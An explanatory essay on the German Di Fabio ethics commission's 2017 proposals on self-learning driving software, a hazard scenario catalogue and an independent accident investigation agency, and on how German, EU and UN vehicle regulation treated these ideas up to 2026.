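# The Di Fabio commission on self-learning driving systems and independent accident investigation

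## The commission and its three proposals

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of fourteen experts that advised the German transport ministry from September 2016 to June 2017. Its task was to set out the ethical conditions under which cars may drive themselves on public roads. Alexander Dobrindt, the Federal Minister of Transport and Digital Infrastructure, appointed the panel. Udo Di Fabio, a professor of public law at Bonn who had sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2011, chaired it. The commission's 20 rules cover subjects including collisions, liability, data and driver training. Three of its proposals concern how machines and public authorities learn. They would limit software that keeps changing itself while the car is in use, set up a central catalogue of hazardous traffic situations run by a neutral body, and create an independent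 public agency to draw lessons from accidents.

### Members and method

The commission first met on 30 September 2016. According to *Automatisiertes Fahren*, Science Media Center's collection of expert comments for journalists, one early aim was to work out how an automated vehicle should behave in an accident and perhaps to give programmers guidelines for it. Armin Grunwald, a technology assessment researcher and member of the commission, warned in the same collection against treating such borderline cases as the main ethical problem. Ordinary traffic already killed about 3,500 people a year in Germany and injured tens of thousands, and he wanted any ethical assessment to consider that total. Christoph Stiller, an engineer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who did not sit on the commission, thought it more important to decide how safe the technology must be before the state allows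 or even prescribes it.

The English edition of the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, published by the ministry (BMVI) in 2017, lists the members. Besides Di Fabio, the lawyers were Eric Hilgendorf, Dirk Heckmann and the former Federal Public Prosecutor Kay Nehm. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann and Christoph Lütge came from philosophy and business ethics. Grunwald, the software engineer Manfred Broy and Henning Kagermann, president of the engineering academy acatech, supplied technical knowledge. Anton Losinger was a Catholic auxiliary bishop, Klaus Müller led the federation of consumer organisations and August Markl led the motoring club ADAC. Two members worked for carmakers: Renata Jungo Brüngger sat on Daimler's board of management, and Ulrich Eichhorn headed research and development at Volkswagen. None of the members, and none of the outside experts the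 commission heard in January 2017, came from an accident investigation body or from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), which approves vehicle types in Germany.

The full commission met five times and rode in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers. Five working groups prepared material on unavoidable harm, data, the interaction of humans and machines, the wider ethical context, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. Kagermann chaired the last, Working Group 5, which dealt with systems that remain open to further development after they leave the factory (*entwicklungsoffene Systeme* in the German text). Section 11 of the report covers this group's subject and contains the definitions of learning software and most of the detail on the catalogue.

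Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). An amended Road Traffic Act took effect the next day, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance*. Parliament had therefore already legislated on automated driving when the commission's rules appeared, so the rules could influence only what came later.

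### Levels, risks and dilemmas

Engineers grade automated driving by levels. At level 2, the human keeps full control and the technology only assists. At level 4, the driver can hand the whole driving task to the system, but only on specified types of road, within a specified speed range and in specified weather. A level 5 vehicle drives itself on every type of road, at every speed and in all surroundings. The commission concentrated on levels 4 and 5 and acknowledged that, in 2017, neither yet existed in marketable form. The English edition can mislead readers because it often translates *vollautomatisiert* (fully automated), the German term for level 4, as "highly automated".

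The commission's central condition for licensing is a positive balance of risks. Under rule 2, the state may license an automated system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Rule 3 makes public authorities responsible for licensing and monitoring, and allows approval despite risks that no technology can remove, as long as the overall balance is positive. An automated car can therefore be licensed even if it causes some deaths that a human driver would have avoided, provided it prevents more harm than it causes. The commission compared this with airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to reduce the danger.

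This is a comparison of totals, but the rules do not say whether the human baseline is the average driver, a sober and attentive one, or the driver of a modern car with emergency braking. The commission asked how much safer a system must be for society to accept it and which methods would give reliable confidence in the result, but it left both questions open. On 21 June 2017, the day after publication, Kagermann told a German Ethics Council conference that the public would want to know what a "significant" gain in safety meant, and whether it meant 99.999 per cent, but that nobody could yet say exactly (transcript in Deutscher Ethikrat, *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern*, 2017).

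The commission defines a dilemma situation as one in which the vehicle must bring about one of two evils that cannot be weighed against each other. In its example, a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead can either drive over the cliff and kill its occupant or drive on towards the children. A choice between a person and a parked car is easier, since rule 7 ranks human life above property and animals. Rule 9 forbids any selection of victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The members reported no consensus on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save, and they asked for further study.

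### Learning and self-learning systems

Developers train a learning system before the car goes into use, and the software then stays the same. The commission's example is an algorithm that recognises objects. A self-learning system also keeps improving itself while the car is in operation. The commission's example of this is software that adapts the vehicle's dynamics to its driver. Both kinds were already in use in 2017. The commission was concerned that each self-learning car would continually update its own knowledge base, so two cars of the same model would grow more different the longer people drove them.

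Kagermann explained the difference between learning and self-learning systems more fully to the Ethics Council, drawing, he said, on the commission's discussions with car companies. In a learning system, the manufacturer trains an artificial neural network on driving data from its fleet. Testers then examine the network, preferably with data from a central source. If it passes, the manufacturer copies it into every car of that type. The manufacturer can keep collecting accident data, and every few years retrain the network and have it tested again, much as German cars undergo periodic inspection. In a self-learning system, the network in each car would learn from the roads its owner drives every day. Kagermann conceded that this could improve its driving on those roads, but the cars would then have "different brains". What a car learned might override behaviour that the test had secured,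 perhaps even ethical rules that programmers had built in. Given the state of research at the time, he advised against self-learning systems and in favour of learning ones.

His objection concerns the basis of type approval, the official permission for a vehicle model. One approval covers every vehicle built to that model, which makes sense only while the vehicles are alike in the respects the authority checked. A trained network that stays fixed meets this condition, even if its reactions are hard to explain. If the network rewrites itself, the test result describes the car only as it was when tested.

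The English wording of rule 18 blurs the distinction by referring to "learning systems that are self-learning in vehicle operation", as if the rule covered a single kind of software. The German original, which the Bundestag printed as an annex to the federal government's response (Bundesregierung, 2017), lists learning systems and systems that are self-learning in operation separately. Both may be ethically permissible if they make driving safer, but the next sentence of the rule is stricter and applies only to self-learning systems.

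### How the proposals connect

The proposal on learning software would bar self-learning systems from safety-critical functions, such as braking and steering, until it is sufficiently certain that they judge situations correctly and meet the safety requirements. Systems that stop learning after training may control the vehicle if they improve safety.

For the scenario catalogue, manufacturers would report hazardous situations that their vehicles had misinterpreted. A neutral body would keep the catalogue and use it to develop general standards, possibly including acceptance tests for new systems.

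The commission proposed an independent public agency in rule 8, which covers dilemmas. Because programming cannot settle such cases in advance, the commission wanted the agency to evaluate experience systematically after the event. It suggested calling the agency either a federal bureau for investigating accidents of automated transport systems or a "Federal Office for Safety in Automated and Connected Transport". The names suggest rather different institutions, since the first would investigate crashes and the second would oversee safety in general.

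Section 11.2 of the report combines these ideas into a loop. Suppose a car mistakes the side of a white lorry for open sky and its automated mode switches off. The manufacturer identifies the error and passes the situation to the catalogue. Testers can then try the same situation on other systems before those reach the road. The public agency also receives it, so that it can look for patterns across manufacturers. In the German text, the catalogue grows for the testing ("zum Testen") of automated driving functions, but the English edition omits this purpose.

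The limits on self-learning also matter to the other two proposals. The results of a scenario test apply to a whole fleet only if every car runs the tested software. An investigator who wants to know why a car failed to brake needs to know which software it was running, which could differ between self-learning cars.

The commission was much less clear about who should do this work. It described an independent body in four places, each time in different words.

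| Place in the report | English wording | German wording | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 8 | independent public sector agency | *unabhängige öffentliche Einrichtung* | Evaluate experience systematically |
| Rule 12 | professionally suitable independent body | *fachlich geeignete, unabhängige Stelle* | Review guidance on deploying and programming automated vehicles |
| Rule 18 | neutral body | *neutrale Instanz* | Hold the scenario catalogue |
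| Diagram of the connected traffic system | state-certified body | *staatlich geprüfte Instanz* | Take responsibility for the catalogue's servers |

The commission did not say whether these are one institution, two or four. The German wording suggests at least two, a keeper of the catalogue and a public agency that receives the keeper's material. Rule 18 and the diagram both call the keeper an *Instanz*, while section 11.2 repeats the exact phrase of rule 8, and refers to that rule, when it describes where the catalogue's situations are sent. A "state-certified" keeper could even be a private company, which rule 8 would not allow for the agency. But the commission adapted the diagram from a 2016 acatech study, so its label may just be left over from that study. The number of institutions matters because a single one that both wrote the acceptance tests and investigated accidents would have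 to judge its own tests whenever a car that had passed them crashed.

In Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering at Darmstadt who sat on the transport ministry's scientific advisory board, said the accident investigation body was necessary and noted that the advisory board had also suggested one. But he would rather have left rules 15 to 20 to people with other expertise. Those rules include rule 18, which contains the provisions on self-learning and the catalogue.

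### The government's action plan of August 2017

The federal government sent its response to the Bundestag on 24 August 2017, nine weeks after the report. It welcomed the commission's results and announced seven measures under the title "Ethik-Regeln für Fahrcomputer" (ethical rules for driving computers), but some of the commission's three proposals fared better than others.

Of the three proposals, the catalogue fared best. The government promised to develop one and hand it to a neutral body "yet to be determined", which would use it to draw up general standards. The wording follows rule 18 closely but omits acceptance tests, and it does not oblige manufacturers to report anything. The plan is vaguer than the commission was about learning software. It requires both learning and self-learning systems to reliably meet high safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle, and to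 respect the ethical guidelines. It does not include the commission's advice to separate self-learning software from safety-critical functions.

An accident investigation office is missing. The closest measure is a promise to continue studying dilemma scenarios and to create the conditions for "a public institution" to accompany that process. This responds to the commission's request for more research on the cases it could not settle, but it falls well short of the proposal in rule 8, because such an institution could accompany a debate about hypothetical collisions without investigating any real accidents.

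### Di Fabio's own statements

The rules are the collective work of all fourteen members, and Di Fabio's dated public remarks about them are mostly general. The law firm Hunton quotes him describing them on publication as initial guidelines that permit automated transport while taking account of safety, human dignity, self-determination and control over data. He was due to give a main lecture at the Ethics Council's conference the day after publication but cancelled at short notice, and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke in his place.

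The fullest first-hand source is a 2018 interview with Di Fabio, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Paternalistisch sind schon die Internetkonzerne unterwegs*. He said he had at first been sceptical about the commission's mix of disciplines, but that it had proved useful because knowing what was technically possible made ethical and legal questions easier to answer. He also suggested that a car should be approved for automated driving only if its driver can retrieve and transfer the data it generates. G7 and G20 transport ministers had taken up the commission's results at once, which he attributed partly to the strength of the German car industry. He wanted Europe to become similarly strong in artificial intelligence so that it could set rules for that as well.

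A later remark, from an interview with Volkswagen, is available only second-hand, in CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). Di Fabio argued that the state must promote technology that significantly lowers accident rates, but must not force citizens to entrust themselves to it. This matches rule 6 and the government's promise that nobody would have to use automated driving. He did not discuss self-learning vehicle software, the scenario catalogue or the accident agency in any of these quoted remarks.

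## Deciding whether a learning system may control the vehicle

Rule 18 allows software that keeps learning while the car is in use only if it makes driving safer, meets the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle, and leaves the commission's other rules intact. Section 11.3 of the report, in the BMVI edition, adds that until this can be shown with sufficient certainty, the state should require manufacturers to decouple self-learning systems from safety-critical functions.

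The commission believed that, with the technology of 2017, self-learning software could be used only for functions that do not directly affect safety. It gave the example of the interface between car and driver, where software could study how a person drives and adapt to it. The commission noted that even this use produces data that companies could use for other purposes, and it wanted drivers to keep control of that data.

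The condition about the other rules is easy to overlook. Under Rule 14, automated driving is acceptable only if attacks on its software cannot do so much harm that people lose confidence in road transport. A car that learns from its sensor data can also learn from scenes an attacker has staged. Rule 9 prohibits choosing victims by personal features, and a test before sale cannot guarantee that a car will still comply after a year of learning on its own.

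The commission wanted learning systems to stay permissible where they make driving safer, and objected only to software that changes while it drives. One diagram in its report even illustrates how to build up knowledge of critical driving functions through end-to-end deep learning, in which a single neural network learns the whole path from sensor data to driving commands.

### From software to approval

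To apply these conditions, an authority would first have to establish whether the software changes in operation. Recording difficult scenes and sending them to the manufacturer does not count as a change, provided the car's own network stays the same until the next release.

If the software does change, the authority needs to know what the changing part can affect. Braking and steering are clearly safety-critical. The commission's example of self-learning already in use is software that adapts the vehicle's dynamics to the driver. This case is less clear, because dynamics include how sharply a car responds to the wheel and the pedals. Interface software that doesn't control the brakes could still cause a crash if it learned to give warnings later because the driver finds them annoying. The commission did not explain how to decouple such software. In practice it would probably mean fixed limits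 on what the changing part can pass on to the rest of the car, so that nothing it learns can alter the behaviour that testers have checked.

Fixed software still needs evidence of a positive balance of risks. Rule 18 requires "safety gains" without specifying a baseline. For self-learning software, the most useful baseline is the same car with its learning switched off. Authorities that compared a self-learning car only with human drivers could approve one that was more dangerous than its fixed version.

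Kagermann's slides for his talk to the Ethics Council on 21 June 2017, *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (Kagermann, 2017), list the unsolved problems of machine learning. At the time, nobody could guarantee confidence levels for a network's results or explain those results intelligibly to users. Small changes to the training data could disrupt a network, and so could training it for too long. These problems also affect fixed networks, so a system that has stopped learning is not necessarily safe.

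The same slides summarise the approval scheme he described in the talk: the same network in every vehicle of a type, a test based on the central scenario catalogue, and periodic retraining followed by another test. Kagermann wrote that self-learning systems in safety-critical functions were "noch nicht empfehlenswert" (not yet advisable). Section 11.3 likewise refers to the current state of the art. Both objections therefore depend on the technology of 2017 and would no longer apply if someone found a way to establish that such systems are safe.

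After retraining, testers need to repeat the old tests along with the new ones, because training adjusts connections that the network uses for many tasks at once. A network that has learned to recognise white lorries may have become worse at recognising cyclists. The cars also have to receive the new version. The commission suggested automatically checking whether a vehicle has installed all critical updates and disabling the automated function if it has not. BMVI presents this as an everyday safety measure, but it would also prevent cars in the same fleet from running different software.

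### Why identical cars are easier to assess

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the cars being alike. Suppose human drivers have one serious accident per 10 million kilometres, and that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate. A system exactly as dangerous as a human driver would then complete n kilometres without a serious accident with probability

e^(−n / 10,000,000).

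This probability falls to 5 per cent when n is 10,000,000 × ln 20, or about 30 million kilometres. If a system has driven that far without a serious accident, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that it does better than human drivers.

A fleet of 10,000 identical cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, covers 150 million kilometres a year and reaches the target in about ten weeks. A single car whose software has become unique would need 2,000 years, because only its own kilometres count.

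This test is demanding even for the fleet. A system twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 serious accidents in 30 million kilometres, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. If the fleet has one accident, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 47 million kilometres, or some sixteen weeks of driving. The kilometres must also resemble those that humans drive, because 30 million kilometres on dry motorways are no evidence of how safely the system drives near children in a residential street.

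Strictly speaking, a retrained network is a new system, so its count of kilometres starts again from zero. If a manufacturer replaced the network every month, each version would collect 12.5 million kilometres, and even a month without a serious accident would give only about 71 per cent confidence. The earlier kilometres keep some of their value if tests show that the new network behaves like the old one in most situations, but then the argument for safety depends mainly on the tests. The commission's worry about self-learning therefore applies, in a weaker form, to any fleet whose manufacturer updates it often.

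The figure of 2,000 years is also somewhat too pessimistic for self-learning cars. They would leave the factory with the same network, and their networks might diverge only slightly, so a statistician could reasonably pool much of their experience. An authority could then approve the learning process instead of one particular network, and limit how far that process may change the car. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act of 2024, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act largely does not apply directly to cars, which the legislature left to vehicle approval law, but the same idea could be used there.

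Whether it would help depends on how tight the limits are. If they guarantee safe braking whatever the car learns, the learning part is in effect already decoupled, as the commission wanted. If they are looser, someone has to show that every network the car could learn within them is safe, and in 2017 Kagermann could not promise that even for one fixed network.

When every car runs the same network, a fault that appears in one car is present in all of them. If cars learned individually, some might not develop it. On balance, the commission's preference for identical software still seems right for braking and steering, because a manufacturer can find a shared fault once and correct it in every car.

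### Who answers for what a car has learned

Section 11.3 raises but does not answer the question of who is ultimately accountable for self-learning systems. Rules 10 and 11 provide a partial answer. Under rule 10, accountability shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the technology and to those who make decisions on infrastructure, policy and law. Rule 11 applies the principles of product liability and obliges manufacturers or operators to keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and to improve them where possible and reasonable.

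This works well enough for a learning system, because the manufacturer chose the training data, had the network tested and can observe one version of it across the fleet. With self-learning cars, the manufacturer would have to observe thousands of networks, each shaped by roads and driving habits it did not choose. Rule 11 does not specify whether the duty to observe extends that far. The two rules also do not specify how manufacturer and operator should divide responsibility, or what happens if a private owner's bad driving has taught the car to drive badly.

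Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The maker of a self-learning car might argue this. The EU's 2024 directive makes that defence harder to use, since it requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. It also expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, according to the Bundestag research service's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

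The answer matters less to accident victims in Germany than rule 10 might suggest, because German law has kept the strict liability of the vehicle's keeper and victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that such claims often fail because the insurer has limited access to the system's data and cannot prove a specific breach of duty. Self-learning would make a breach even harder to prove, because the software might have changed since the crash.

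### Whether this was a matter for an ethics commission

Hermann Winner, the Darmstadt engineer, complained to Science Media Center that the report gave programmers hardly any concrete guidance and that others had already described many of its rules as rather abstract goals or wishes. He objected that rules 15 to 20 called for other expertise.

The commission had technical members, including a software engineer and a carmaker's head of research. But Rule 18 also raises the question of how much uncertainty pedestrians should have to accept when they never agreed to the experiment. Engineers can estimate how likely a self-learning car is to misjudge a situation, but that question is for the public to decide, and an ethics commission is a reasonable place to start.

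Winner's criticism is stronger against section 11.3. Whether self-learning software is good enough for safety-critical functions is a technical judgement that goes out of date. The commission did not say what would count as sufficient certainty, who should decide whether engineers had reached it, or when to review the question. A body with more engineers might have proposed a test.

### Law and practice in 2026

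In 2026, companies such as Waymo and Tesla use an approach similar to the central retraining in Kagermann's scheme. They train their networks centrally on data from their fleets and send finished versions to the cars as software updates.

German law reaches a similar result without mentioning machine learning. The stated aim of the federal government's 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation. The resulting Act allows level 4 vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. It also turns some of the commission's rules into technical requirements. The vehicle must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

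The details are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), an ordinance. Once a vehicle has an operating permit, the KBA must approve any change to it before use. The KBA must revoke the permit if someone alters the vehicle without approval and it no longer meets the permit's conditions, or if the vehicle stops complying with the Act's technical requirements, including the ban on weighing lives. Manufacturers must give the KBA access to software and algorithms on request. The test cases for a permit must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. This is close to the commission's positive balance of risks, but the ordinance does not specify how much safer the vehicle must be or with what confidence this must be shown.

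A car that rewrote its own driving software would hardly fit these provisions, since each change would need approval before the car could use it. A manufacturer might argue that the KBA had approved the learning function along with the car, so what the car learns is not a change to the vehicle. The wording does not rule this out, but the manufacturer would still have to convince the KBA that the car remained safe. The ordinance also requires cars to record their software version along with monitoring data, but in a self-learning car the version number would no longer identify the network that was driving.

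Under a testing permit, which normally runs for up to four years, the KBA can grant exemptions from most of the ordinance's requirements, but someone must supervise the vehicle constantly and be able to override it immediately. Such a permit is the most obvious way for a manufacturer to gather evidence for self-learning in safety-critical functions. The rules for regular operation remain largely untried. The KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany held a level 4 operating permit, so it had not yet had to decide what to retest when a manufacturer retrains such a vehicle's network.

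EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs type approval for fully automated driving systems. The research service's summary of it includes no special provision for learning in operation. The regulation matters more because it limits how much evidence can be collected: in May 2026, EU type approval was still restricted to small series of 1,500 vehicles a year. With the invented figures used above, 1,500 cars would need sixteen months to drive 30 million kilometres, and a manufacturer would almost certainly update them before then.

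UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to run a management system for software updates, identify the software behind approved functions and check before each release whether the update affects an approval. The rules are written for software released in distinct versions, which self-learning software is not. ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification from 2024, gives guidance on artificial intelligence in safety-related vehicle functions, from training data to monitoring in use. It is voluntary, and the AFGBV still refers manufacturers to two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448.

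The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared validation method. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as their effective date. The regulations move away from the kind of approval Kagermann sketched. According to the regulatory index GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's Japanese co-chair explained at a session in March that the drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service.

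Such an approach could suit software that changes often, because the authority assesses both the initial product and how the manufacturer controls changes to it. It might one day accommodate self-learning. But it also requires authorities to trust the manufacturer's own account more. How they should handle a retrained system is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, which records the working group's plans for 2026 and beyond, lists "system updates" among the topics for future work.

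## Building a scenario catalogue and testing against it

The scenario catalogue in rule 18 was meant to turn errors that manufacturers had recognised into general standards and possibly acceptance tests. The commission called handing over such scenarios sensible and technically desirable, but it neither proposed a duty to report nor specified what information the catalogue would need.

The commission suggested only one trigger for a catalogue entry: the vehicle misreads its surroundings, and automated driving ends as a result. The German text that the federal government sent to parliament leaves open who notices the misreading, whereas in the transport ministry's (BMVI) English edition the vehicle itself notices it. The German version makes more sense, because a car that has mistaken a lorry for open sky has not detected its mistake. Even so, the trigger would miss some of the most dangerous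 errors. If the car misreads its surroundings and drives on, automated driving does not end and nobody makes an entry. It would also miss a car that detects everything correctly but drives too fast.

### The acatech study

The idea predates the commission and goes back to *Neue autoMobilität*, a 2016 acatech study edited by Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center. The commission's diagram is based on the same study. Forty institutions took part, and Dobrindt's ministry, carmakers, suppliers and an insurer helped fund it. Three later members of the commission were involved. Kagermann led the review, Hilgendorf belonged to the advisory circle and Broy worked in the infrastructure group.

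Lemmer's project group expected approved cars to meet risky situations that nobody had foreseen, because technology and traffic keep changing. It proposed "kollaboratives Lernen" (collaborative learning), based on a concept by the organisation SafeTRANS. Cars would record risks in everyday driving, experts would evaluate them across many vehicles, and every car on the road would receive the improvements. Near misses would be especially valuable. The observations would also inform the standards for type approval, the choice of test scenarios and the models used in simulation. The commission kept most of this process but described a narrower input, errors that manufacturers had already recognised.

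The group wanted an accredited body to run the platform, which probably explains the "state-certified" label in the commission's diagram. It also thought manufacturers and public authorities would have to agree on the process, and pointed to civil aviation as a model.

Its chapter on testing explains why a catalogue seemed necessary. Manufacturers usually tested a new assistance system over 100,000 to a million kilometres, far too little to prove that an automated car is safer than a human driver. Lemmer calls this problem the "Freigabefalle" (release trap). It is worst on motorways, where accidents are rare and where the first automated systems were likely to appear. One option was to install the functions in production cars and evaluate them while humans remained in charge. This could yield 100 million to a billion kilometres, but whenever the driver intervened, nobody would learn what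 the system would have done. Testing selected situations avoids most of the uneventful driving.

### From one event to a hundred tests

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead of an automated car, and the car brakes too late. Someone has to record the event before it can be added to the catalogue. The car's interpretation is unreliable, because if its software took the pedestrian for a shadow, the log will show a shadow. The catalogue therefore needs the raw sensor data or a second source. The acatech group wanted each car to have a permanent monitoring unit independent of its other systems.

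Next, the manufacturer removes personal data such as faces, number plates and the exact place and time. But blurring a face changes the picture the software has to recognise, and a local newspaper report may still be enough to identify the people in an unusual crash. It is safer to rebuild the scene with an artificial pedestrian with the same height, clothing and path.

The keeper of the catalogue then describes the event in general form. In 2018 Till Menzel, Gerrit Bagschik and Markus Maurer of the Technical University of Braunschweig distinguished three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is written in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses from behind a parked car". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as a car speed of 20 to 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a tester can run it.

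Whether the car can stop depends on its speed v, its reaction time t and its braking deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the results for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead are as follows.

| Speed of the car | Stopping distance | Result at 15 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.7 m | Stops with 10.3 m to spare |
| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | Stops with 6.5 m to spare |
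| 40 km/h | 13.3 m | Stops with 1.7 m to spare |
| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | Still moving at 29 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 25.7 m | Still moving at 47 km/h |

The limit is 43 km/h. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 5 m/s², it would need 17.9 metres to stop from 40 km/h and would no longer stop in time.

The pedestrian's speed has a less obvious effect. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path, and the car is 1.8 metres wide. Braking from 50 km/h, the car reaches the pedestrian's line after about 1.2 seconds. Someone running at 3 m/s has just got across by then. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s has just stepped into the path, and the car hits them at 29 km/h. Someone walking at 0.75 m/s reaches the path only after two seconds, when the front of the car is almost four metres past their line and the car has nearly stopped. Testing only the fastest and slowest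 pedestrians would therefore miss the frontal collision.

Combining five speeds, five distances from 10 to 30 metres and four walking paces turns one event into a hundred concrete tests. The car can stop before the pedestrian's line in 72 of them. Real situations have many more parameters, including light, rain, clothing and oncoming traffic. Ten parameters with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, which would take one simulator about three years at ten seconds per run. Testers therefore have to choose, and they usually concentrate on the boundary between stopping and hitting, here around 43 km/h. They add random samples from the rest of the range in case the software fails somewhere unexpected.

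Testers run most tests in simulation and repeat a few on a track with a dummy. The simulation is only as good as its model of the sensors, and in 2016 the acatech group listed verified models of sensors, scenes and human behaviour as work still to be done. On a track, a test driver can push an ordinary car to its limits, but an automated car chooses its own manoeuvres, so testers have to change its surroundings instead.

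### Setting the pass mark

A sensible rule would require the car to avoid every collision that a good system could avoid, and to reduce its speed as far as possible in the others. If the rule were that the car must never hit the pedestrian, every car would fail some of the 28 tests that braking alone cannot solve. Comparing the car with a human driver would allow avoidable collisions. A driver who needs 1.2 seconds to react and has the same brakes can stop within 15 metres from speeds up to about 31 km/h. If the pass mark were set by this driver, an automated car could hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h and still pass, although it was technically able to stop. This would satisfy a loose reading of the positive balance of risks, but it would waste much of the safety that automation offers.

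A test that fixes the car's speed at 50 km/h also takes away the car's most important decision, which is how fast to drive. Under rule 5, the commission wanted cars to drive defensively and anticipate danger so that critical situations do not arise. A careful driver slows down beside a row of parked cars before anyone appears. The test should therefore start earlier and let the car choose its speed.

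The share of passed tests does not show how dangerous a car is on the road either. One failed scenario might occur every 100,000 kilometres and another every 100 million, so the first would matter a thousand times more if the consequences were equally bad. A catalogue of errors does not show how often each situation occurs, because nobody reports the many times it ended well. Lemmer's group also found that engineers lacked an agreed measure of how critical a situation is, which they would need to compare human and machine performance.

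The tests have to be repeated after every software change, which favours simulation, because few companies could bring a car back to the track each time.

### Running the catalogue

Who runs the catalogue affects what it will contain. Manufacturers know their systems best, but if they ran it together they could keep embarrassing scenarios out or agree on easy tests. An approval authority such as the KBA is independent of them, but it can withdraw a permit, which gives companies a reason to report as little as possible. In American aviation, pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. This separation comes close to what the commission probably meant by a neutral body.

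If reporting is voluntary, the company that reports most helps its competitors and looks the least safe. A duty to report would be fairer, but the legislature would have to define precisely what counts as an error. California had trouble with a similar rule, which required companies testing automated cars to report how often the automated mode was switched off for safety reasons. The companies interpreted the rule differently and drove on different roads, so their figures were hard to compare. A cautious test driver also made a system look worse.

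A duty to report would also have to fit rule 15, under which vehicle keepers and users generally decide whether to pass on their data. The commission's chapter on data suggested that parliament could get around this by creating a legal basis for processing data relevant to controlling the vehicle. Scenarios should raise few objections anyway if they are effectively anonymised.

Trade secrets are easy to protect in the pedestrian example, because the catalogue needs the positions and movements of the car and the pedestrian but not the software's calculations. They are harder to protect when the error is one of perception. To reproduce the white lorry case, other companies need to know the light, the paint and the angle of the camera, and these details may reveal a weakness in a particular sensor. A competitor whose car also uses radar might find the scenario useless. Whoever runs the catalogue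 could restrict the sensor data to testers and publish only a general description, but then outsiders could not check whether the description is right.

If tests are public, every manufacturer can prepare for them and outsiders can see what a pass means. But publishing them also encourages companies to tune their cars to the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute less during it than on the road. With automated cars, this can happen unintentionally, because a network trained on a hundred published variants can learn those variants without learning to detect pedestrians in general. A sensible compromise is to publish the logical scenario and its ranges but draw the concrete values at random for each test, so that manufacturers have to prepare for the whole range.

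No scenario catalogue of this kind covers situations that nobody has recorded. In 2016 Lemmer noted that researchers had not yet tried to identify all possible traffic situations. Experts can invent scenarios by asking what each sensor might miss, and search programs can look for combinations that make the software fail. Both methods depend on what their designers thought to include. The remaining protection is to limit where the car may drive, which the commission also recommended in rule 5, and to keep monitoring it after approval.

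### What Germany and others have built

The federal economics ministry was already funding the PEGASUS project when the commission met. From 2016 to 2019, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes used it to develop methods and a scenario database for testing a level 3 system on motorways. The acatech group had pointed out that levels 4 and 5 would need further work. A successor project, VVM, took on that work from 2019 to 2023 and concentrated on city junctions. Both were temporary research projects, and neither had the power to collect errors from every manufacturer.

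The government does not appear to have ever publicly named the neutral body it promised in August 2017.

International standards have since adopted the method. ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a process for using scenarios to evaluate safety on motorways and similar roads. It groups dangers by whether they arise from perception, other traffic or control of the vehicle. It covers how to derive and use scenarios but does not provide a catalogue of reported errors.

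EU Regulation 2022/1426 is closer to the acceptance tests in rule 18. It contains a minimum set of traffic scenarios, such as lane changes, turning and emergency manoeuvres, and manufacturers must add others relevant to where their vehicles will drive. They must also report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities once the vehicles are in service. But the regulation does not set up a neutral body to turn these reports into tests for everyone.

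Shared databases exist separately from this duty. The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI launched Safety Pool, which lets organisations contribute scenarios and use those of others. Participation is voluntary. The EU-funded project SUNRISE, which ran from 2022 to 2025, worked on giving testers common access to several existing databases. Common access avoids the need for a central owner, but the databases have to describe scenarios in compatible ways, and a manufacturer can still withhold its worst errors.

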